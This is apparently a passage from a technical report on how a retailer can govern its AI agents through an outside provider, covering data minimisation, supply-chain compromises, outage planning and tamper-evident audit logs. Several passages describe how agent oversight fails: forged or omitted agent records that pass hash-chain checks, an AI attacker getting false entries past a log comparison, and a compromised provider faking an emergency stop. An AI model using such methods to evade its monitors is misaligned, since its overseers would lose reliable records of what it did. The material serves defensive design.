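Oswal and Cadeddu's remedy is to let the customer set a limit on disclosure in its own environment. The provider's settings can allow less disclosure than this but not more. The limit is off by default because they feared that requiring customers to set it up would make it too hard to add new actions. They have no evidence about how many customers turn it on. The retailer should turn it on from the start. Millstone applies the same idea to permissions. The owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do with it, and the rules for a particular agent can only restrict it further.

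The system also limits disclosure by keeping only parameter names for undefined actions. The database table has no column for values, so a programming mistake is unlikely to store them there. The entry for the refused courier booking might contain the names "pickup_address" and "customer_phone", but not the customer's address. The names can still reveal something about the business, such as a planned service it hasn't announced.

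### What an intruder or insider could gain

Someone who controlled the provider's systems could read the records of many tenants at once, including their rules. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) that access rules show an attacker which accounts are most worth compromising. For example, the retailer's rules might reveal which employee can approve large refunds.

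Credentials could be even more useful to an attacker. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, keeps the credentials for important systems with a separate broker instead of the agent. A compromised agent then can't use them to bypass the checks, but the broker becomes a more attractive target. If an outside provider runs the broker for all its tenants, one break-in could open systems at every one of them. The retailer can avoid this by keeping the key to its mail system on its own gateway and using the service only for verdicts.

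The intruder could also change those verdicts. *KedgeFlow* assumes that an agent may be malicious, but its guarantees no longer hold if someone compromises the people or software that administer the rules. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in the component that makes its decisions. Re-evaluating past decisions could expose false verdicts if the intruder doesn't also control the evidence, but the forbidden emails would already have been sent.

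*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) demonstrates such consequences on SAGA, a research system whose central provider registers agents and decides which of them may contact each other. A compromised provider could extract users' private data, allow forbidden contact and admit users without checking their identity. It could also ignore an order to revoke an agent while telling the owner that it had complied. The retailer's emergency stop would then appear to work while the agent kept sending emails.

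They then compared defences. Requiring several copies of the provider to agree on every operation gave the strongest protection, but cut the system's capacity for its most common requests to about 1% of the original. Monitoring the provider's traffic and database kept about 95% of the original capacity, and having customers send test requests kept about 85%.

None of these defences stops a compromised provider from copying the data it receives. Replacing a faulty component can restore correct verdicts but can't undo the leak of an email address. This is the strongest reason to limit what the provider receives, even when its security looks good.

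### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies use to reach models from many developers and manage the keys for them. On 24 March 2026, someone published two tampered versions on PyPI, the public index for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the added code searched for secrets such as cloud credentials and database passwords and sent them to an address LiteLLM did not control. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed either version to replace every credential on the affected systems.

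LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's time is safer to plan around because PyPI runs the index and LiteLLM's advice covers installations over an even longer period. The number of affected companies was probably much smaller than the number of downloads, since automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

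One victim was Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to major AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. Mercor said it was one of thousands of firms affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

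The incident isn't an argument for running everything in house, though. LiteLLM says it did not affect customers of its hosted service or users of its official packaged gateway, which fixed the exact versions of the software it used. It endangered companies that downloaded the new versions themselves. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version. The case also involved tampered software, whereas a break-in at a hosted governance provider could expose the stored records of all its tenants.

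A retailer that hosts its own gateway should therefore pin the version it uses and wait a few days before installing ordinary updates. The wait should not apply to security fixes. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* describes a later flaw that could let an attacker read and change the gateway's database. Because attacks began within 36 hours, a three-day wait would have been too long. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns* reports that the US cybersecurity agency confirmed attacks using another flaw.

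### Suppliers behind the provider

LiteLLM's founders traced the March incident to one of their own suppliers. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain that their process for building and publishing software included a security scanner called Trivy. They hadn't locked it to a specific version, and they believe a compromised copy gave the attackers LiteLLM's publishing credentials. So a company that used Mercor could have been exposed through a scanner it didn't know about.

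Chen and Anwar (2026), in *Fortress and Gatekeeper*, call this dependence *transitive trust*. A customer trusts the company it deals with, and so unknowingly relies on that company's suppliers. Their example is a November 2025 breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. OpenAI's own systems were not breached, but OpenAI still had to identify and warn the affected users, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

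Mixpanel learned of the theft on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, 16 days later. OpenAI could not work out which users to warn until it had that data. It notified users within 48 hours, but on 19 December it had to add that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users.

The stolen data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no passwords, payment details or conversations. Chen and Anwar argue that such data is still dangerous because it makes fraudulent messages more convincing. A governance provider's minimised records carry the same risk. A fake alert that names a real repair firm and the time of a real blocked email could easily persuade an employee to log in to a phishing site.

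Chen and Anwar also argue that certificates and annual audits lose value between inspections. Mixpanel's breach began with fraudulent text messages to its staff, and an audit months earlier could hardly have predicted which of them would respond. Their study covers one incident through public documents, so it can't show how common such breaches are. But it gives the retailer a reason to ask which other companies will receive its data. A provider that uses a judge model, for instance, may be sending the retailer's fault descriptions to the model's developer. A contract can require the provider to disclose such suppliers, but the retailer should find out who they are before it sends any data.

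### Safeguards at the provider

*Separate keys for each tenant* limit the harm from one stolen key. Oswal and Cadeddu sign each tenant's records with a separate key that never leaves a dedicated key-management service. A signature helps reveal changes to a record but doesn't hide its contents. Encrypting each tenant's stored records with a separate key could hide their contents, but the service would still have to read an email's details to check them, so an intruder in the running service might read them too.

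*Isolation* keeps an attacker who breaks into one component from reaching the others. LiteLLM's tests, security scans and publishing steps all shared one environment, so the compromised scanner could reach the publishing credentials. Its founders decided to separate these steps. A governance provider should similarly separate its tenants' data, ideally with a different database and credentials for each tenant. An administrator account with access to every database would still undo much of the benefit, as would a tampered update sent to all of them.

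*Short-lived credentials* are less useful to a thief. According to PyPI, an attacker can use a stolen long-lived token much later, even if nobody noticed the original break-in, but must use a short-lived one immediately. Short-lived credentials help less against an intruder who still has access and can request new ones.

*Two-person approval* means no single employee can change a rule. NIST warns that an administrator with access to the rules can make unapproved changes or damaging mistakes, and calls for logging and auditing every change. A second approver can stop a bad change before it takes effect. For changes that loosen the retailer's rules or send more of its data to the provider, the second approver should work for the retailer. Approval gives little protection if the approver doesn't read the change, or if an insider can edit the database directly. Updates to the checking software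 also need two-person approval, because altered software could ignore the rules.

*The provider's own agents* need the same controls as its customers' agents. Oswal and Cadeddu's company uses agents to process records, deliver evidence to customers' security systems and keep identity data consistent. These agents get their credentials from the same system as customers' agents, request permission from the same decision point and obey the same emergency stop. Their permissions are separate from those of customers, and the service checks an agent's credential before it accepts an internal action, so a customer's agent can't gain internal powers just by naming that action correctly.

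This removes a privileged route around the checks, but Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that it doesn't prove the checks are correct. NIST adds that an attacker might trick an administrative agent into doing something the attacker has no permission to do. Such an agent may also log in with a simple key where a human would need a second form of identification. The retailer should therefore require both approvers of a rule change to be people, even if an agent drafted the change.

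## Planning for delays and outages

Even a provider that receives little data and can't change the retailer's rules can stop the retailer's agents by answering slowly or not at all. Delays are usually a smaller problem than outages, because most agents already spend far longer waiting for their language model. No single outage setting works well for every action, so the retailer should let harmless actions continue, check ordinary ones against a local copy of the rules, and hold the few that could do lasting damage.

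### How much time the checks add

*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes GAAT, a system that reads the records agents produce as they work and intervenes when it finds a violation. With five agents processing orders for an online shop, GAAT took a median of 8.4 milliseconds to detect a violation and 127 milliseconds to act on it.

In a test of 5,000 synthetic operations, 250 of which were violations, GAAT prevented 98.3% of the violations and missed about four. The researchers also report 99.7% on 12,000 more realistic traces, with about 37 misses. Since 37 is about 0.3% of all the traces, this figure seems to count harmless traces as successes. If 5% of the traces contained violations, 37 misses would mean a prevention rate of about 94%.

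Timing in these tests starts when the software finishes recording a step. GAAT then has to act before the operation completes, and in about 15 of the 37 misses the two happened at almost the same time. Holding each email until a verdict arrives avoids this race, but the agent has to wait for every check.

If each wait lasts 127 milliseconds, a task with 200 checks takes about 25 seconds longer. Checks on the same machine can be far quicker. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, measured 2.6 microseconds per check on a laptop, or about half a millisecond for all 200. Their program verifies a signed permission and compares the request with its limits, without contacting another machine or a language model. (Both work for VotalAI, which sells a governance product.)

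*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) breaks the delay down by step. The broker holds the credentials for cloud systems and makes approved changes on an agent's behalf. It added 28 milliseconds to changes on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 137 milliseconds on AWS. Verifying the permission and matching it to the request took less than 0.3 milliseconds. On AWS, looking up the current state of the target took 85 milliseconds and getting a temporary credential took 47. A deployer who wants faster checks should therefore first look at how many other systems each check contacts.

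| Design | What the measurement covers | Median per check | Added by 200 checks in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dantuluri and Sundi | Permission check on a laptop | 0.0026 ms | 0.0005 seconds |
| Fatmi | Rule check and record on one machine | 2.24 ms | 0.4 seconds |
| He and Yu, Kubernetes | Check, live lookup, credential and record | 28 ms | 6 seconds |
| GAAT | Detection and enforcement on a three-machine cluster | 127 ms | 25 seconds |
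| He and Yu, AWS | Check, live lookup, credential and record | 137 ms | 27 seconds |
| Central gateway in the GAAT tests | Check at a single shared gateway | 340 ms | 68 seconds |

These systems did different jobs on different machines, so the table shows only the rough scale of the delays. Whether 25 seconds matters depends on the task. If the agent's model takes two seconds to choose each action, 200 actions take 400 seconds, and the checks add about 6%. An agent that makes thousands of quick database lookups would slow down much more, so it would benefit most from local checks.

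Medians also don't show how slow the slowest answers are. In the GAAT tests, 1% of interventions took longer than 192 milliseconds. If the retailer treated anything slower than that as no answer, and slow answers occurred independently, 87% of tasks with 200 checks would include at least one such failure. Ordinary delays can therefore cause frequent failures when the time limit is tight, so a limit of a second or two would probably be better.

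Heavy use can have the same effect. He and Yu's broker peaked at 240 requests a second on AWS, and beyond that AWS began rejecting requests for credentials.

Record-keeping can slow the checks too. Because each log entry is tied to earlier ones, signing every entry before releasing the action makes requests queue. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest saving the entry, releasing the action and signing the entry shortly afterwards. They regard signing later as a security decision, because tampering with the entry could go undetected until the service signs it.

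### Failing closed or open

When no verdict arrives, a fail-closed service blocks the action and a fail-open one lets it proceed. Oswal and Cadeddu prefer failing closed, because a fail-open service's guarantees hold only when nothing is wrong. They accept that an outage then stops every governed agent, so the service has to be as reliable as the most critical of them.

The case for failing open is that most actions are harmless. Suppose the retailer's agent sends 10,000 emails a month during working hours, or about 57 an hour, and 1% of them break a rule. Blocking all emails for an hour would delay about 57 of them and stop, on average, fewer than one that breaks a rule. This calculation assumes that outages happen at random, but an attacker who can make a fail-open service unreachable can choose when the outage happens and send whatever they like during it.

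The GAAT researchers measured a version of this trade-off by forging the records that their checker relies on. When the system failed closed, 1.3% of the forgeries got past it and availability fell by 8.2%. When it failed open, 18.4% got past and availability didn't fall. The checker was running throughout, so these figures don't show what happens when it is unreachable, and in a complete outage a fail-open service would check nothing.

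In a related test, agents left records out instead of forging them. Failing closed helps only if the system notices that something is wrong, and here it did not lower the attack success rate, which was 7.7% in either mode. It still reduced availability by 11.5%.

Existing systems make opposite choices about what to do when a policy check can't be completed. Fatmi describes one that denies or postpones an action when a rule is missing, a check times out or the system fails. It did so in all 200 tests of timeouts and emergency stops.

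DefenseClaw, a Cisco tool that checks coding agents such as Claude Code, fails open by default. It lets actions proceed both when its gateway is unreachable and when the gateway returns an error or an unreadable answer. Cisco's *Fail modes* explains that disabling a developer's tool while the checker restarts would be worse than a brief gap in checking. That is reasonable for a laptop, but the configuration Cisco recommends for "strict" production use by a single tenant also lets actions through when the gateway is unreachable. Only the configuration for regulated services with several tenants blocks actions in both cases.

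DefenseClaw's configuration also contains an older fail-mode setting for each agent. It defaults to "closed" but has no effect on the scripts that do the blocking. Cisco's editor labels the setting as old, but someone reading the configuration file could easily conclude that the system fails closed. A buyer should disconnect the service to test how the system responds.

### When stopping is dangerous

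Blocking an action isn't always safe. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) note that an overly strict rule may leave a robot frozen mid-task, and that many physical tasks can't safely pause. For example, a robot holding a heavy box above someone's head needs to put it down. Their framework can pause or stop a task, return to an earlier state, or hand control to a person. In simulations, about 91% of its recovery attempts succeeded.

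Software agents have milder versions of this problem. The retailer's agent might cancel a courier booking and then lose contact with the service before making the new one, leaving the customer with no collection. The retailer could avoid this by treating the cancellation and the new booking as one action with one verdict. If a customer reports smoke coming from a washing machine, the agent should be able to reply with a fixed safety message that staff approved in advance, even when the service is down.

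A fail-closed service also gives attackers a way to stop every agent. In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) proposes a design for settings such as hospitals. It requires agents to confirm regularly that their rules are current, so an attacker who blocks the network for long enough can halt every agent in the affected area. Sharma still considers halting better than acting on outdated rules, but recommends backup routes and a second confirmation service in another region. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. If a commercial provider runs the service, one such attack could halt all its customers' agents.

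### What the availability figures mean

A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. Suppose the retailer's agent and its governance service each work 99.9% of the time, and the agent can act only while the service is working. If they fail independently, both are working at once 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999), so the agent can't act for about 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8.

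The service may depend on several components. Oswal and Cadeddu use a rule engine, an identity service, a database and a key-management service. If every action needed all four as well as the agent, and each worked 99.9% of the time, the agent would be unavailable for about 44 hours a year. Failing open would cut this to 8.8 hours, but the agent would then spend about 35 hours a year acting without complete checks.

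A second checker can greatly reduce downtime if it fails independently of the first. If two independent checkers each work 99.9% of the time, both will be down together for only about 32 seconds a year. But if a tenth of the first checker's outages also hit the second, perhaps because both load the same faulty rule, they will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. Making the backup independent therefore reduces downtime more than making it slightly more reliable.

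When companies share a service, an outage affects all of them at once. Suppose 500 companies each run their own service with 99.9% availability, and the services fail independently. The chance that five or more are down at any given moment is about one in 6,000, and all 500 would practically never fail together. If the companies instead share one service with the same availability, they all lose it at the same time, for about 8.8 hours a year.

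The average downtime for each company is the same in both cases. It might be lower with the shared service, since a specialist provider may run the system better than the companies could. But if the retailer, its repair firms and its couriers all use the same provider, none of their agents can take over another's work during an outage, and the provider's support staff have 500 customers to help at once.

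A shared service is more likely than separate services to fail for everyone at once, which is one reason market concentration matters to regulators. Separate services can also fail together, though, since many might run on the same cloud or use the same open-source checker.

### Two outages of shared security services

Outages at two security companies, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, show how such failures spread. Both began when the company sent out a change to its customers' checks, though neither involved a service for governing AI agents.

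CrowdStrike's software runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack using rules the company sends out. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released a faulty update for Windows at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, the update made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly.

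CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a new rule, which checked a 21st piece of data, and the software, which supplied only 20. As a result, the software tried to read past the end of the list. The mismatch had never caused a crash before because earlier rules of this type, and the tests, accepted any value in the 21st position. About 99% of the affected product's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

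Local checkers can still fail together if one provider updates them all at once. CrowdStrike's customers could already choose to run an older version of its software, but that choice didn't cover rule updates. The company has since started releasing rule updates in stages and letting customers control when and where they are installed. The retailer should ask for the same control over any checker that a provider updates.

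The slow recovery from the CrowdStrike outage is less relevant to a governance service. CrowdStrike's software runs in the core of the operating system, so its failure brought down the whole computer. A faulty remote governance service would normally stop only the agents' actions, and the provider could repair it in one place.

The Cloudflare outage is a closer parallel because Cloudflare's checks sit in the path of each request. Cloudflare carries traffic for websites and can score each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a database change on 18 November 2025 doubled the size of a file used for scoring. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the scoring module failed.

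Requests that depended on the module began returning errors at 11:28 UTC. The monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) saw a significant percentage of the Cloudflare-dependent services it tracks fail within minutes. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. An outage that long uses about a third of the downtime a service with 99.9% availability is allowed each year.

An older version of Cloudflare's software kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used it to block bots also turned away many real visitors. Failing open or failing closed doesn't help here, because those settings apply only when no answer arrives. A governance service could similarly start allowing or denying everything. The retailer could detect this by regularly submitting one test action that should pass and one that should fail. Customers whose rules didn't use the bot score noticed nothing,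 which is a good reason to keep the approved list separate from any judge model.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes an outage in which many customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was also down. Cloudflare's own security systems slowed down the staff trying to fix the fault. The retailer should keep the switch to local checks on its own systems, because it may be unable to use the provider's dashboard during an outage.

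In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished a programme to prevent similar outages. Its systems now keep the last working configuration when they can't read a new one. If no working configuration is available, they fail open or closed depending on the product. Bot scoring fails open, because letting in some bots is better than taking websites offline. Failing open wouldn't suit an agent that can pay out large refunds.

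### An outage plan for the retailer

The retailer should first sort the agent's actions by how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. It can then choose what happens to each kind of action during an outage.

| Action | If it goes wrong | During an outage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up an order | Little harm | Continue and keep a local record |
| Add a note to a case | Staff can correct it | Continue and check the note later |
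| Email a repair firm | Nobody can recall the email | Check a local copy of the approved list, then hold emails once the copy expires |
| Refund a customer | The money is hard to recover | Allow small refunds up to a fixed total, and send the rest to staff |
| Export customer records | Severe and permanent | Block |
| Warn a customer about a dangerous machine | Delay could injure someone | Send the fixed safety message and alert staff |

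GAAT divides operations in a similar way. In tests, the riskiest 18% failed closed, the 35% with medium risk went to a safer route, and the remaining 47% only raised an alert.

The local copy of the rules needs an expiry time. In He and Yu's broker, stored information about withdrawn permissions expires after five seconds, and the broker then blocks everything. Sharma suggests 60 seconds for healthcare. In Sharma's example, 5,000 clinical agents each make 100 recommendations an hour, so a minute's delay in lowering a dose limit could affect about 8,200 recommendations. A short expiry makes sense there, but a copy that expired after five or 60 seconds would not have lasted through the Cloudflare outage.

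The retailer's approved list changes much more slowly. If the retailer removes a repair firm about once a month, the chance that a removal falls within a three-hour outage is about 0.4%, so a four-hour expiry would be reasonable. An emergency stop must take effect sooner, so the retailer should be able to cut off the agent's access to the mail system at its own gateway.

Local copies can't enforce a limit that several agents share, so the retailer could divide the allowance among them in advance. If five agents may refund $1,000 a day in total, each could refund up to $200 during an outage.

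Next, the retailer needs a second route for actions that can't wait, with different software, a different network connection and a separate login. During the 2025 outage, Cloudflare reduced the effects on two of its services by moving them to an older version of its software. That version had the same fault, but it did less damage there.

For the retailer, the most independent second route is review by a person. A three-hour outage during working hours would hold up about 170 emails. At two minutes each, two members of staff could review them all as they came in. The design by He and Yu includes a similar route, in which authorised operators can sign an emergency override. The override has its own rules, raises an alert and leaves a permanent record, and the agents cannot access the credentials it uses.

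The plan should also cover the return to normal. Cloudflare's system repeatedly recovered and failed again because good and bad versions of the file alternated. The retailer should therefore wait until the service has been stable for perhaps half an hour before relying on it again. It should then release the held actions gradually, because releasing a backlog all at once can cause a second outage. After Cloudflare restored the file, a rush of login attempts made its dashboard hard to use for another 50 minutes.

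The service should check each held action again before releasing it, since a customer may have cancelled the repair in the meantime. Some actions may also have gone through just before the outage without the agent receiving confirmation. He and Yu attach a unique identifier to each change so that their broker can check in the target system whether the change has already happened. In 50 simulated crashes, the broker never made the same change twice.

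Finally, the retailer should rehearse the plan. Cloudflare set up backup access to 18 important services, then ran a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. Before that, only a handful of people could use its emergency access. The retailer can run a much smaller drill by disconnecting the service on a quiet morning and trying one action from each row of the table. It should repeat the drill with a service that responds slowly, returns errors or approves everything.

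Staff should also confirm that someone receives an alert each time. Oswal and Cadeddu found that one of their own systems had a list of alerts that it never evaluated and a readiness check that could never report a failure. At least one drill should last longer than the four-hour expiry, because the agent can still send emails using the local copy until then.

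## Keeping records that let others check the provider

A governance provider decides which emails may go out, records its own decisions and reports how well its checks work. The main evidence of whether the service stopped a forbidden email therefore comes from the provider itself. The retailer can cheaply reduce this problem by comparing the provider's log with its own mail server's log and by sending test emails that the service should block. Signatures, secure hardware and outside audits also help, but they can't make up for a missing record.

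### Replaying one decision

Suppose a customer complains that on 4 March the support agent sent her address to Northside Repairs, a firm she has never heard of. An auditor looking into the complaint needs six things from the provider's log:

| Field | Example | What the auditor can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Support agent 3, as shown by its credential | Establish which agent made the request |
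| Action | "Send email", with a fingerprint of the full request | Match the entry to one particular email |
| Rule version | "Approved firms only", version 12 | Apply the rule in force at the time |
| State | The approved list as it stood at 10:02 | Use the same facts as the service |
| Verdict | Allowed | Compare it with the result of the replay |
| Time | 4 March, 10:02:14 | Find the email in other systems' logs |

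The auditor gets the email from the retailer, computes its fingerprint and confirms that it matches the entry. The auditor then runs version 12 of the rule on the email, using the saved list. If the replay refuses the email, the service made a mistake. If the replay allows it, the service applied the rule correctly, and the auditor has to find out who put Northside Repairs on the list. The log format in the 2025 GaaS paper wouldn't support this replay, because it has no column for the action.

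Oswal and Cadeddu argue in their paper on disclosure that a fact should come from a party that can't lie about it without detection. The retailer's software supplies the email's fingerprint, since only the retailer has the whole email, and the retailer can recompute the fingerprint later. But the provider's server has to record which definition of "send email" applied. If the agent's side could supply that field, a false value would look like a true one in the signed log. The server therefore rejects any request that contains an unexpected field.

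*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the separate server that issues approvals has no approval on file. Zhao counts this as a violation, provided the server's log is complete, because the agent's own software wrote the confirmation. If the retailer wants a person to approve large refunds, a system outside the agent should record each approval, with its amount and recipient.

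### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log uses a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint covers both its own content $e_i$ and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

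Here are three linked entries, with invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10:02, email to Northside Repairs, allowed | none | 7c1f |
| 2 | 10:05, email to an advertising firm, allowed | 7c1f | e42a |
| 3 | 10:09, email to Hill Repairs, allowed | e42a | 09b6 |

The service also signs each entry with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't create one.

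Suppose an employee of the provider wants to hide the mistake in entry 2 and changes "allowed" to "blocked". The entry's fingerprint becomes, say, 5d83, which no longer matches the e42a stored in entry 3. The employee could put 5d83 into entry 3, but that changes entry 3's fingerprint, and the old signatures don't fit either entry. The employee can't make new signatures without the private key. The mismatch shows the auditor where the chain first breaks, but not what entry 2 used to contain or who changed it.

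*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of five kinds of tampering on ten-entry logs, including changing a field, deleting a middle entry, and forging the first entry while patching the link to it. The checker detected all 500 attempts, but the simulated attacker never had the secret key used to write entries. The system uses the same key to check entries, so a customer who received it for checking could also forge them. Signing entries with a private key and checking them with a public key avoids this problem.

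None of the five attacks removed the newest entries. Such a removal is harder to detect because the shortened log still verifies. The usual remedy is to give the latest fingerprint to an outside party. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents from a separate machine, allows for this. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists trusted timestamping services and transparency logs among the options. It also warns that if the log is kept within the operator's systems, others must still trust the operator.

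An operator with the keys can do much more than an outside attacker. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that someone with access to both their database and their signing keys could rewrite the whole history and sign it again. Every check would pass, and only a person with an earlier copy could detect the change. The retailer should therefore collect the latest fingerprint often, perhaps every hour. If it had saved 09b6 at 10:10, it could prove any later change the provider made to the three entries.

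### Actions that never reach the log

Even an intact hash chain doesn't show that its records were complete or accurate when they were written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the records of a coding agent called aider, then made the agent's software write false records. The software left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. All 28 records still passed the chain's check, but a separate ledger of the traffic between the software and the model exposed all of them as false.

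Records can also omit material by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. When the model proposed several calls at once, or one with an invalid argument, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

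Some designers openly accept this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, states that its system protects the events it receives but does not try to guarantee that every event arrives.

Zhao gives a short proof that signatures can't solve the problem. Suppose the support agent sends three permitted emails in one version of March. In another version, it also sends a fourth, forbidden email that bypasses the service. The provider's log contains the same three signed entries in both versions. An auditor who reads only that log must reach the same conclusion in both cases, and so can't establish that every email followed the rules.

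A claim such as "every email followed the rules" is easier to disprove than to confirm. One authenticated violation disproves it, but confirming it requires a record in which any violation would have appeared. Zhao therefore recommends three possible findings: supported, contradicted and undecidable. For an undecidable claim, the auditor should name the record that would have settled it.

If every outgoing email has to pass through the retailer's mail server, the retailer can use that server's existing log to check the provider's. It should compare the two logs in both directions. An email delivered without a verdict bypassed the service, and one delivered despite a "blocked" verdict means the block failed. An "allowed" verdict with no delivery may be an ordinary mail fault or an invented entry. Successfully blocked emails never reach the mail server, so the retailer's gateway should also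 log each request it sends to the provider and the answer it gets.

This kind of comparison detects altered records much better than careful reading does. Dai and colleagues altered copies of agents' records and compared them with the outside ledger, using rules they had fixed in advance. They found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a related test without the ledger, the AI reader with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

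An AI attacker that knew the rules still got 35 false entries past the comparison by reusing genuine sentences. After a small fix, the comparison caught all 50 of the attacker's next attempts. These tests involved coding agents rather than a governance provider's log, but they suggest that the retailer should get a second record before paying for a more capable reader.

Other companies can supply further records. The model's developer may keep copies of requests and replies, and in one set of tests all 708 stored copies matched the researchers' ledger exactly. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. A courier company could do this for each collection the support agent books, but the retailer can't count on the courier agreeing to take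 part.

### Checking outside the provider's systems

If the retailer checks the log by looking for a green tick on the provider's dashboard, it is still trusting the provider. Checking exported entries with a separate program, as Oswal and Cadeddu's customers can, avoids this.

The retailer also needs to know whether the export is complete. If it asks for all of March and receives entries only up to 20 March, every signature and link can still be valid. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose own system handled this incorrectly at first, say that an export should state which period it covers and whether it contains everything from that period. If the software can't confirm completeness, it should report the export as incomplete.

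A single record can also be incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a verification company's survey of 3,413 public web addresses. The company excluded 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A fingerprint of half a page can be correct, signed and permanently stored, but it is evidence only about that half. Each record should therefore state whether the reading finished and what it left out.

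### The verifier that checked nothing

Oswal and Cadeddu's system included a program that was supposed to recheck signatures and links regularly, but it verified nothing for fifty days. It could still report that it was ready because its status depended on the absence of errors, and it found no errors because it checked no entries.

One of their software tests had a similar problem. It made 49 comparisons between an automatically generated table and a handwritten one. After someone deleted the handwritten table, the test compared the generated table with itself, so it could no longer fail.

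The provider should therefore report how many entries it verified in the past day, next to how many it logged. The retailer shouldn't rely on those counts alone, but should also regularly test the system by giving it violations to catch. Zhao suggests testing audits in a similar way, by planting known violations, then deleting records or re-signing a shortened log, and counting how often the auditor reaches the right finding.

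The retailer can test the blocking and the verification separately. To test the blocking, it can have an agent send forbidden emails to an unlisted address that the retailer controls, so a failure harms nobody. The emails should look ordinary, or the provider could treat them specially. To test the verifier, the retailer can give it a copy of the log with one entry changed, another with one deleted and a third without its newest entries. The verifier should reject all three, although it can detect the missing newest entries only if someone has saved a fingerprint that covers at least one of them.

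Sending one forbidden email a day as a test would reveal a complete failure within about a day instead of fifty. Detecting partial failures takes more tests. If a judge model misses 5% of violations, 20 varied tests have a 64% chance of including at least one miss, and 59 tests raise that chance to 95%. Even a perfect score on 59 tests is evidence only about the kinds of violation the retailer included.

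### Proof that a check ran

Secure hardware can provide evidence about a single check as it happens. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to give users of someone else's agent evidence that its advertised safety filter, or *guardrail*, ran. A governance provider could use the same method to show the retailer that it ran the agreed check.

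The method relies on a *trusted execution environment*, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The filter's code must be public. When the code loads, the hardware computes its fingerprint. After the filter processes a request, the hardware signs a statement containing that fingerprint and a fingerprint of the request and the response. The user computes the same fingerprints from the public code and the messages, then checks them against the signed statement. In tests, this exposed every attempt to change the filter's code, the signed statement or the response.

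Running the filter and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer in the secure setup than on an ordinary machine. The reported average is 34%, although the four listed measurements average 30%. Each signed statement added about 100 milliseconds. The secure setup cost 18.5 times as much per hour, but that was still only about $140 a month instead of $8.

Jin and colleagues warn that a filter can run exactly as published and still be wrong, so showing that it ran as published does not prove safety. On a set of real chat messages, one of their filters caught only 54% of the unsafe ones, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. Attackers can also practise getting past the filter, since its code is public.

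The user has to trust whoever runs the secure hardware, which in these tests was AWS. If the retailer also bought its governance service from AWS, it would still have to trust AWS despite the proof. The retailer should also make sure the proof covers the rules and the approved list, because correct code gives wrong verdicts if the list is wrong. A proof exists only for actions that reached the filter, so the retailer still needs the comparison with its mail server.

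### Auditors and the companies that pay them

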